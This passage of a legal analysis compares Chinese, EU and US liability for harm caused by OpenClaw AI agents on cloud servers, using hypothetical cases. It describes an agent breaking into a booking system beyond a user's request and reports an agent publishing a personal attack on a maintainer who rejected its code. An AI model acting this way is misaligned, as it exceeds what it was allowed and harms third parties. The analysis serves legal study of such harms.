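Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies in March 2026. They had already urged caution about AI in general. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, a translation of official guidance from October 2025, tells lower-level offices to use the same AI systems as their superiors instead of choosing their own.

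Local governments were promoting the same software to businesses. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed free deployment services and development subsidies for OpenClaw projects, the legal publisher Conventus Law reports. In July, Wuhan published a draft plan to subsidise the tokens that companies use to develop or apply agents, according to Merits & Tree. Shenzhen was also experimenting with an OpenClaw-based agent for government services, according to Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026).

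The two policies are less contradictory than they look, because a ministry holds secrets that a one-person company doesn't. But they leave small businesses with a mixed message about risk. The restrictions matter more for liability than the subsidies, because they are further evidence of what cloud companies should have known by March, and a district government's grant doesn't excuse carelessness.

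### When a user could go to prison

Users, installers and skill authors also face criminal law. Conventus Law lists offences that could apply, some with surprisingly low thresholds:

| Conduct | One way to reach the threshold | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking data from a computer system without authority | 10 sets of login details for financial services, or 500 for other services | 7 years |
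| Secretly controlling other people's computers, for example through a back door added during installation | 20 computers, or losses above 10,000 yuan | 7 years |
| Selling a skill that secretly steals passwords | Illegal gains above 5,000 yuan | 7 years |
| Collecting personal information illegally | 50 highly sensitive items, or 5,000 ordinary ones | 7 years |
| Providing hosting or other technical help for online crime | Help for three or more people | 3 years |

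An agent could collect 5,000 names and phone numbers in an afternoon, so a user who asks for a customer list without thinking about its source could be in serious legal trouble. Conventus Law also counts employees who use OpenClaw to export their company's customer database among those at risk.

These offences generally require intent or knowledge. The user in case B asked for a lawful booking and did not know about the break-in, which should protect them even though corrupting a database could otherwise count as the offence of damaging a computer system. Someone in Bird's position would be at greater legal risk if they learned that the agent had found a way around a website's rules and then asked it to go further.

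The last row of the table covers hosting companies. Conventus Law would extend the offence to those who "should have known" about the crime, but the Criminal Code requires knowledge of it. A cloud company that rents servers to thousands of ordinary OpenClaw users falls well short of that requirement, unless it keeps serving customers it knows to be criminals.

### A national AI law

Chinese lawmakers may eventually answer some of these questions directly. China Policy reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation. On 31 July, the planning agency said it would speed up a national AI law. Merits & Tree expects such a law to clarify who is responsible for what. Wang expects narrower laws on particular risks, because AI products change quickly.

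*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, drafted by an expert group led by Zhang and Yang, sets out when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse of AI. It is a proposal from legal scholars, not a government bill.

Courts have not yet settled who is liable when an agent causes harm. In March 2026, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that in international disputes over agents, it was unclear whether the model developer, agent developer, platform, user or government was responsible, and that there was "no precedent to follow". The copyright cases and the chatbot ruling are still the closest guides for disputes within China.

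### The test cases under Chinese law

The consumer in case A has a good claim against the cloud provider. Publishing an image with an open gateway looks like fault under Article 1165, and the provider can't rely on the rules on wrongs committed by users, because the consumer did nothing wrong.

The provider would probably blame the intruder. Article 1175 makes a third person who causes damage liable for it, and a court might decide that the intruder and the provider each contributed. If the court could not tell how much each contributed, Article 1172 would divide the loss equally and the provider would owe 4,000. The consumer could avoid this division by suing for breach of contract, because Article 593 keeps a party liable to the other side even when a third person caused the breach. Article 186 lets the consumer choose between a contract claim and a tort claim.

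The contract's liability cap is the next obstacle. Under Articles 496 and 497, a company must draw attention to standard terms that limit its liability, and a term that limits it unreasonably is void. Article 506 also voids any term that excludes liability for property loss caused by gross negligence. A provider that had seen the emergency centre's warning about fragile default settings and still shipped an open gateway would struggle to argue that this was only ordinary negligence.

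The consumer may not recover everything, because Article 1173 allows a court to reduce compensation when the injured person contributed to the loss. If the judge assigned the consumer 20% of the blame for not having a backup, the consumer would receive 6,400 of the 8,000. The judge would also have to accept that the law protects the deleted files, since Article 127 leaves the protection of data to other laws. The bill for restoring the files is easy to prove.

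Case B is much harder because the tour company would struggle to prove fault by the user or the cloud provider, and the provider received no notice before the damage. Article 1197 doesn't help either, because it makes a provider share a user's liability, and here the user may have none. The Ultraman reasoning would apply to the provider only if it had promoted the agent for getting past full booking pages or had ignored earlier complaints of the same kind.

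The remaining possible defendants are the developers, for not requiring approval before risky steps, and the model provider, if it knew its model was prone to reckless actions. The tour company would need technical evidence to prove a claim against either, and a foreign defendant might be hard to sue in China. The company would also have to show that its 100,000 in lost business resulted from damage to its database, since courts are cautious about income lost without damage to property.

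If the tour company can't prove that someone was careless, it will probably have to bear the 100,000 loss itself. The old Tort Liability Law allowed courts to divide a loss according to the circumstances when nobody was at fault. Article 1186 of the Civil Code now permits this only where another law provides for it, and no law does so for AI agents.

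## How European Union law assigns liability

The European Union has no single law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. A cloud provider's liability depends largely on whether a court regards it as the host of its customer's software or as the maker of its own. The Digital Services Act gives hosts broad protection. From 9 December 2026, makers can be held liable under a new Product Liability Directive without proof that they were careless.

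### The hosting exemption

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 6, a company that stores information for a customer is not liable for that information as long as the company has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. To be exempt from claims for damages, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the material or blocks access to it.

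The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, list cloud computing among hosting services. A company that rents out a bare server therefore has a good claim to the exemption when a customer installs OpenClaw on it. That claim is open to doubt because Article 6 concerns information a customer stores, whereas the loss in case B came from what a program did while it was running. The article also mentions illegal activity, so lawmakers probably meant it to cover more than stored files, but the EU's Court of Justice does not seem to have applied it to an AI agent.

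Article 6 should not protect the provider when the provider supplies the image. The exemption covers information that comes from the customer, and recital 18 rules it out for information that comes from the provider itself. In case A, the customer picked the image from a menu but contributed nothing to it, and the open gateway was the provider's own work. The photographs and tax records that the consumer uploaded afterwards are customer information, so the exemption covers them even if they are on the same server as the provider's image.

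Article 8 forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. This gives a provider a strong argument against the claim that it should have watched every agent, but the rule does not address whether the provider should have tested its own image before release.

Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose the exemption merely because it searches for illegal material voluntarily, in good faith and with care. A provider could scan its own addresses for open gateways without much legal risk. Leaving a gateway open is careless but not in itself illegal, so finding one wouldn't give the provider knowledge of illegality.

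Victims can give a host that knowledge by sending it a notice. Under Article 16, a notice counts if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. If the agent in case B kept attacking, the tour company could send the provider the server's address and the records of the break-in. A provider that ignored such a notice would lose the Article 6 exemption for what happened next, but the tour company would still need another rule that made the provider liable, because Article 6 doesn't create liability.

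### eBay, YouTube and Russmedia

A host can also lose the exemption by becoming too involved in what its customers store. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company complained that sellers were offering counterfeit and unauthorised products on eBay. The Court of Justice held that a marketplace may store offers, set its terms and charge for the service without losing the exemption, but loses it if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the offers or control over them, for instance by promoting them or improving their presentation.

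The Court ruled more favourably for hosts in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). A music producer had sued YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-sharing company Cyando, over uploads that infringed copyright. The Court held that YouTube's indexing, search function and automatic recommendations did not show that it knew about particular illegal uploads, and that general awareness that some users break the law was not enough.

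A cloud company that advertises OpenClaw looks active, but it is promoting a lawful program, whereas eBay was helping to sell the very items that L'Oréal complained about. A provider does not learn from advertising an agent that one customer's copy will break into a boat company's booking system, and under *YouTube* a vague awareness that agents sometimes misbehave would not count as knowledge either. The case law on active hosts therefore does little to help the claimant in case B, and the claimant in case A doesn't need it because the fault lay in the provider's own material.

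*Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, concerns personal data. Somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that the operator was jointly responsible for the data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The operator should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and checked that the advertiser was the person described. The hosting exemption did not shield it from liability for breaking data protection law.

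That reasoning would apply well to a site like MoltMatch, where at least one dating profile used a model's photographs without her consent. It applies less easily to a company that rents out servers, because the company publishes nothing and doesn't decide why its customers use personal data. Even so, the judgment weakens any cloud provider's claim that the hosting exemption covers a leak. The GDPR requires companies that process personal data for others to protect it properly, and it lets people claim compensation, including for distress.

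### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It settles a question that Chinese lawyers still argue about by making software a product, whether the customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. A finished agent such as DuClaw and an image would both count as products.

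Information is not a product under the directive. The Court of Justice reached the same conclusion under the old law in *Krone*, where a reader was hurt after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Wagner, 2026), an expert statement to the German parliament, concludes that the same applies to a chatbot that gives terrible medical advice. This rule helps suppliers of agents less than it helps makers of chatbots. In cases A and B, OpenClaw runs commands itself, so the harm doesn't come from a user acting on bad advice. The directive's recitals mention software that causes damage "through its execution", which describes an agent well.

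The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, corrected in May. Products placed on the market on or before 8 December stay under the 1985 rules, which do not compensate people for deleted files. A consumer who lost photographs through an OpenClaw cloud image in spring 2026 therefore can't use the new directive.

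It is less clear which rules apply when somebody starts a server in January 2027 from an image that the provider published in November 2026. For ordinary goods, EU product law applies to each item rather than to the model, so two identical kettles can fall under different rules. A claimant would argue that each server contains a new copy, while the provider would argue that it placed the software on the market once, when it published the version. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. OpenClaw changes so often that the new rules could soon cover most images.

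### Free software inside a commercial product

Article 2 of the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, contributing code doesn't count as supplying a product, and neither does publishing it in an open repository, unless the publishing happens in the course of business. Non-profits are normally exempt too, unless they charge for the software, or take personal data in exchange and use the data for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

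The OpenClaw Foundation gives the software away and relies on donations, so it probably qualifies for the open-source exemption. Users pay the foundation nothing, even if, as a claimant might argue, some of its sponsors are cloud companies that earn money from the agent. The foundation's position would be weaker if it sold a hosted version.

Under recital 15, a company that builds free software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in the free code, while the people who wrote the code remain exempt. Germany put this rule into the text of its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A cloud provider that assembles an image from an operating system, OpenClaw and its own settings looks very much like the manufacturer that recital 15 describes.

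The directive covers anything supplied in the course of business, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so the provider can't avoid it by arguing that the software in its image is free. AWS's image would count, since it comes with a paid server.

A provider could also argue that it only passes on somebody else's program and is therefore a distributor, with much lighter duties. This argument is more plausible for an unmodified copy than for an image with a preset gateway, firewall and model. The provider would still be a manufacturer if it put its own name on the product, so Baidu and Volcano Engine would be manufacturers if they sold DuClaw and ArkClaw in Europe.

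A manufacturer is also liable for components within its control, including online services that the product needs in order to work. This probably covers a model that the provider connects by default but not one that the user chooses and connects, since merely making a connection possible or recommending a brand does not amount to control. Likewise, the provider would be liable for a skill it had preinstalled, but not for one the user found on ClawHub.

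If a flaw in OpenClaw's own code made the image defective, the provider would have to pay the victim and could not recover the money from the foundation under the directive. Commercial software suppliers don't have this immunity, but a small company can get similar protection if the manufacturer using its software agrees by contract not to seek the money back.

### When the manufacturer is outside the EU

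Many sellers of OpenClaw images are Chinese or American, and a consumer in Lyon will not want to sue in Shenzhen. The directive provides a series of other defendants:

| Party | When it is liable | OpenClaw example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective | The cloud provider, for its own image |
| Maker of a component | The component made the product defective and was within the manufacturer's control | Possibly the provider of the preset model |
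| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European subsidiary that first supplies the image in the EU |
| Fulfilment company | The EU has no importer or representative | Hardly relevant, since the rule concerns storing, packing and sending goods |
| Distributor | The victim can't identify anyone above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | A reseller |
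| Online platform | As for a distributor, and only if consumers would think the platform or someone under its control supplied the product | A cloud marketplace |

The rule in the last row would decide many claims about third parties' images. If a European consumer started NetBridgeData's image, which has an open port and a guessable token, from Alibaba Cloud Marketplace, NetBridgeData would be the manufacturer. Its disclaimer of all liability would have no effect on the claim. If the company had no importer or representative in the EU, the consumer could ask the marketplace to name someone in the EU who was liable.

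Even if the marketplace had no answer, it would be liable only if an average consumer would have thought that Alibaba Cloud, or a seller under its control, was providing the image. A listing with the seller's name in large letters would protect the marketplace. A button that starts the image on Alibaba Cloud's own servers, with one bill from Alibaba Cloud, would weigh toward liability. Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act uses the same test to decide when a marketplace loses the hosting exemption under consumer protection law.

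Companies liable for the same damage have joint and several liability. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 member states, reports that Denmark proposes to keep an extra rule. Under this rule, once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, a distributor would have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

### What makes an agent defective

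A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and who it was for. A cloud company that advertises an agent to people with no technical training must meet their expectations. A gateway that an administrator would routinely check may still make a product for beginners defective.

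Warnings give the company only limited protection from liability. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Huawei Cloud's risk notice comes fairly close to such a list. It would still matter in deciding what users could expect, but it would not excuse an open gateway.

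Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A provider would therefore find it hard to avoid liability for an agent's break-in by arguing that nobody could have predicted it. As in China, the provider can still avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has used this defence successfully in Germany in 40 years.

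Manufacturers also remain liable if they control a product's software and fail to supply the updates it needs to stay safe. But if a customer negligently ignores an update, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. Most OpenClaw images leave updates to the user, so defendants could often argue that the user was negligent, though a court might hesitate to say that of a beginner who didn't know the update command on Lightsail.

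### Proof and disclosure

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. That would be difficult for someone who has never seen the provider's build instructions, so Article 9 lets a court order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. In case A, the evidence could include the image's settings and the tests the provider ran before release. The provider may have to compile it in a form the victim can understand.

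The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations, although the company can try to prove otherwise:

- The company doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- The case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

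The last presumption seems well suited to AI agents, because a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The court can presume the causal link in the same way.

Wagner points out that Articles 7 and 10 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive contradict each other. Under Article 7, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective, but under Article 10 the court only presumes that it is. The Court of Justice will have to decide which is right.

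The directive leaves the disclosure of evidence held by third parties to national law, so a consumer who sues only the cloud provider may be unable to get the model provider's records of the model's instructions to the agent. The German government expects about 1,000 disclosure requests a year in Germany and estimates that a company will need 40 minutes to answer each. This estimate seems optimistic, since nobody is likely to reconstruct an agent's decisions from several companies' logs in that time.

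### Photographs but not lost business

The directive protects only human beings and compensates them for only three kinds of harm: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. Compensation can include the cost of restoring files, but if the victim can restore everything from a backup for free, there may be no loss to compensate.

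The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. The directive covers a laptop used for both work and private life, but not a file used for both. If the consumer in case A did some freelance work, and 3,000 of the 8,000 was spent restoring tax records also used for that work, the directive would cover only the other 5,000.

The directive does not cover leaked data, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand in Europe will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. Since agents are much more likely to book, buy and delete things than to injure anyone, the directive leaves out a large part of the harm they can do.

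Wagner calls the exclusion of business property outdated and its results absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a damaged private car can claim under the directive but the owner of a damaged delivery van can't. He would like Germany to cover both but doubts that EU law allows it, because the directive generally bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

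For the losses the directive does cover, Article 15 prevents any contract or national law from limiting what the injured person may claim. Tencent Cloud's $100 cap would therefore not apply, and neither would the limit in AWS's terms, under which a consumer might recover $120. Article 15 protects only the injured person, however. If an agent destroyed a stranger's holiday photographs and the provider paid compensation, the provider could still try to recover the money from the user under the contract's indemnity. A user who is a consumer would then have to rely on other EU rules, which void unfair terms in standard contracts.

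### Which countries have adopted the directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Many were running late. The table uses Reed Smith's late-summer survey for every country except Germany. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, wrote that the German parliament would vote on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it passed the law that month.

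| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the countries in the second row, such as Slovakia and the Netherlands, were aiming for the autumn and may have finished since.

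The delay affects victims because a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it. Judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but a Spanish judge may be unable to read compensation for deleted files into a statute that doesn't provide it. The victim might then have to sue the Spanish state for the delay. The law of the country where the victim lives usually applies, provided the product was on sale there, so a consumer in Germany could rely on the German law against a provider based in Luxembourg.

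National laws will differ slightly even once they are all in place. Finland won't let manufacturers plead that science could not have revealed the defect, while Germany will, except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose easier conditions for the presumption in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It works through regulators and fines, and it gives each party a separate role:

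| Role | Main duties | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design the product securely, ship it with safe default settings, check the components, and fix flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years | Probably a cloud provider, for its own image |
| Distributor | Check that the product has the required marking and documents, and stop supplying it if it seems not to comply | A reseller of somebody else's finished product |
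| Open-source steward | Have a security policy, help developers handle flaws, and cooperate with regulators | Probably the OpenClaw Foundation |

Lawmakers created the steward's role for organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward has far fewer duties than a manufacturer and is exempt from the fines, which for a manufacturer can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A distributor that sells a product under its own name, or changes it substantially, becomes a manufacturer.

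A manufacturer that uses free components must choose them carefully. If it finds a flaw in one, it must report the flaw to the component's maintainer, fix it in its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix. Providers in the European market would therefore be legally required to give the kind of help that Tencent's security team already gives OpenClaw.

Most of these duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.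 For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month.

If the provider in case A learned that intruders were getting in through its image, it would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of finding out and send the full notification within 72. It would also have to tell the affected users, which would help them more than the reports to the authorities.

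The Cyber Resilience Act covers products and the remote services that a manufacturer designs for them, but generally leaves standalone online services to other cybersecurity law. An agent that opens in a web page, as ArkClaw does, may therefore fall outside the Act while still counting as a product under the Product Liability Directive. It is also debatable whether the Act covers an image that never leaves the provider's servers.

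Victims can't claim compensation under the Act, but from December 2027 it could help them win product liability claims. A provider that ships an image with unsafe default settings breaks a mandatory safety rule, and the court must then presume that the image was defective.

### The AI Act and the abandoned liability directive

The AI Act also relies on regulators. It distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so neither the consumer in case A nor someone booking a holiday in case B would have a deployer's duties. A cloud company that sells an agent under its own brand would be a provider under the Act.

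The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned, or subject to its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The exemption does not cover anyone who charges for the system. As in product liability law, the OpenClaw Foundation has a stronger claim to exemption than a cloud company does.

Most of the demanding duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A general assistant that sorts email isn't high-risk, but it can become so if a business uses it to rank job applicants. The business may then take on the provider's duties because it has changed what the system is for. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 (from August 2026) for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built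 into products that already have their own safety rules. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks from them, which could include an agent attacking other people's systems. A breach of this duty might support a claim against the model provider in case B, but the Act itself doesn't give the tour company a right to damages.

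The European Commission tried to fill part of this gap in September 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which Wagner thinks was the right decision.

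The withdrawn directive would have covered losses that product liability leaves out, but it would probably not have helped the tour company. OpenClaw is not normally a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the company would still have had to show that somebody was careless.

### The test cases under EU law

Suppose that in case A the provider places its image on the market after 8 December 2026 and the consumer lives in Germany. The provider is the manufacturer, the open gateway is a defect, and the deletion of private files is damage the directive covers. The consumer doesn't have to prove that the provider was careless, and Article 13 prevents the provider from reducing its liability by blaming the intruder. The provider would owe the full 8,000, whereas a Chinese court might award 4,000 in a claim based on fault. As in China, a court could reduce the sum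 if it blamed the consumer for having no backup.

The consumer could add a claim under the GDPR because the intruder also had access to the tax records. The GDPR claim is the better one for anyone whose server dates from before December 2026.

The outcome is very different if the consumer installed OpenClaw by hand on a bare server and opened the gateway while following an online guide. The consumer would have no product liability claim, because the server was sound, the foundation's free software is exempt, and the guide is information rather than a product. The consumer would probably have to bear the 8,000 loss. If the provider's staff wrote the guide, the consumer could still try a negligence claim under national law, since the hosting exemption would not cover the provider's own advice. The exemption would probably protect the provider if another customer wrote the guide.

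In case B the kind of offer hardly matters, because the directive protects only individuals, so the tour company can't claim under it. If the owner ran the business as an individual, the claim would still fail because the booking database is for professional use. The 100,000 in lost business would count only if it resulted from damage that the directive covers. If the same agent had wiped a stranger's private photo collection, the stranger could have sued the provider of the image without having a contract with that provider.

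The tour company has to turn to national law, which the directive leaves in place. German law protects business property, and a court could treat the corrupted database as damage to property, with the lost income as a consequence. In a 1968 case about a poultry farmer whose vaccinated chickens died, the German Federal Court of Justice held that once the farmer had shown the vaccine was defective, the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault. If the tour company could show that the agent or its model was defective, this rule would help it against a commercial supplier, which might be the provider of the image or of the model. On a bare server, the cloud company would have supplied neither the agent nor the model, so the rule would help only against the model provider.

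The user made a harmless request to book a boat trip, so a German court would probably not find them at fault. French law might treat them more strictly. It makes the person who uses and controls a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of carelessness, and it compensates financial losses more readily than German law. French lawyers disagree about whether software can be a "thing" under this rule, and the user could argue that they never controlled the agent. If a French court rejected both objections, the user would owe the tour company 100,000.

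## How United States law assigns liability

American courts would decide most claims over AI agents under state law, so the tour company in case B could win in one state and lose in another. Two federal statutes apply in every state. Section 230 protects online services from claims over other people's information, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers computer break-ins. California's law matters most among the states because many AI companies are based there and its courts are hearing the first lawsuits over agents' attacks.

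### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The victim of a libellous letter can sue the newspaper that printed it. If somebody posts the same letter on an internet forum, the victim can sue the person who posted it but not the forum. The statute doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

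Unlike the Chinese and European hosting exemptions, this protection doesn't end when the service learns of the problem. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in fake advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained repeatedly, but a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable for its delay in removing the advertisements.

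Section 230 works reasonably well for what an agent writes. Yao describes an incident from February 2026 in which a software maintainer rejected code from an agent with an OpenClaw-style set-up. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him that its operator hadn't reviewed. If the attack was defamatory, Section 230 would probably protect the website that displayed it and the company that rented out the server. The model provider has a weaker defence, because the statute denies protection to anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and the provider's model wrote the attack. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who drafted Section 230 in Congress, have both said that it doesn't cover text from a company's own generative AI. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question.

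The statute is harder to apply to an agent's acts. The tour company wants compensation for a break-in, not for anything published, though a cloud provider could argue that the agent's commands were only information passing through its server. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court let a city penalise rental websites for processing bookings of unlicensed homes, because handling a transaction is different from publishing a listing. A court could easily decide that an agent's booking, or its break-in, isn't publishing either.

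Section 230 should not protect the provider in case A. OpenClaw's code came from somebody else, but the provider chose to leave the gateway open, and the consumer is suing over that choice.

### Snapchat's speed filter and Character.AI

Judges have separated product design from publication most clearly in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at very high speed. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. Two of the families alleged that Snap knew many users expected the app to reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour.

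A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in 2021. It reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and that Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective. *Lemmon* is still precedent in the Ninth Circuit, but the court refused to extend it in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). In that case, a man sued the dating app Grindr because it had matched him, at 15, with adults who assaulted him. The court held that his claims depended on Grindr's role in publishing its users' information.

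The two decisions support the distinction between checking an image and watching every agent. *Lemmon* helps the consumer in case A, whose complaint is about how the provider set up the image. *Grindr* helps the provider against a claim that it should have read customers' messages to find a dangerous agent.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* extended the design argument to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The defendants relied on the constitutional protection of free speech rather than Section 230, but the judge was not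 prepared at that stage to call the chatbot's output speech.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies. This part of *Garcia* is the most relevant to cloud providers, but Garcia alleged that Google had done much more than rent out servers, by contributing money, staff and AI technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

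### Liability for helping a wrongdoer

Even without Section 230, a claimant must prove secondary liability to make a host pay for a customer's wrong. Yao starts from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, which extends liability to people who give "substantial assistance or encouragement" to another's breach of duty. The Supreme Court has interpreted such rules narrowly in recent years.

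*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong. Knowing that terrorists used their services and failing to remove them wasn't enough. The companies offered everyone the same services, and their recommendation systems treated the group's videos like any others. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court relied on general principles about aiding a wrong, so lower courts can use its reasoning in other cases.

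Copyright owners used to be able to establish liability more easily. Two wedding-dress designers, Mon Cheri Bridals and Maggie Sottero, sued Cloudflare because shops selling knock-offs used its services to protect their websites from attacks and make them load faster. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and continued to contribute materially to it.

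Cloudflare won a copyright case in 2021 because its contribution to the infringement was too small. *Cloudflare Isn't Liable for Providing Services to Alleged Infringers* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the designers who sued had to show that Cloudflare's service "significantly magnifies" the infringement or was an essential step in it. Making the shops' pages load faster did neither, and the shops could have continued without Cloudflare. A company that stored the pictures would have been at greater risk of liability. IPWatchdog's *Cloudflare Tests Limits of Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2021) argued that hosting and distributing infringing material was clearly a material contribution, which left only the question of whether the host knew and could have taken "simple measures" to stop it. MediaPost's *Cloudflare Defeats Copyright Claims Over 'Rogue' Ecommerce Sites*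 shows that Cloudflare used this distinction in its defence by contrasting itself with hosting providers.

The Supreme Court removed most of that risk for hosts in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, a household internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and in 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of contributory liability. Justice Thomas wrote that a company is not liable "for merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will misuse it (quoted in Kirkland, 2026).

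Since *Cox*, a copyright owner has to prove that the company intended its service to be used for infringement. According to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, the owner can do so only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes, so Cox had done neither.

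Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the new rule. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that she would have kept the material contribution test and left room for other forms of secondary liability.

| Decision | What the claimant had to prove | A general host | A company that markets a particular agent |
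|---|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* (terrorism) | Conscious, culpable participation through knowing and substantial help | Safe if it treats a wrongdoer like any other customer | Safe unless it gives the wrongdoer special help |
| *Mon Cheri* (copyright, before *Cox*) | Knowledge, plus a service that magnified the infringement or was essential to it | At risk if it stored the material and ignored notices | The same |
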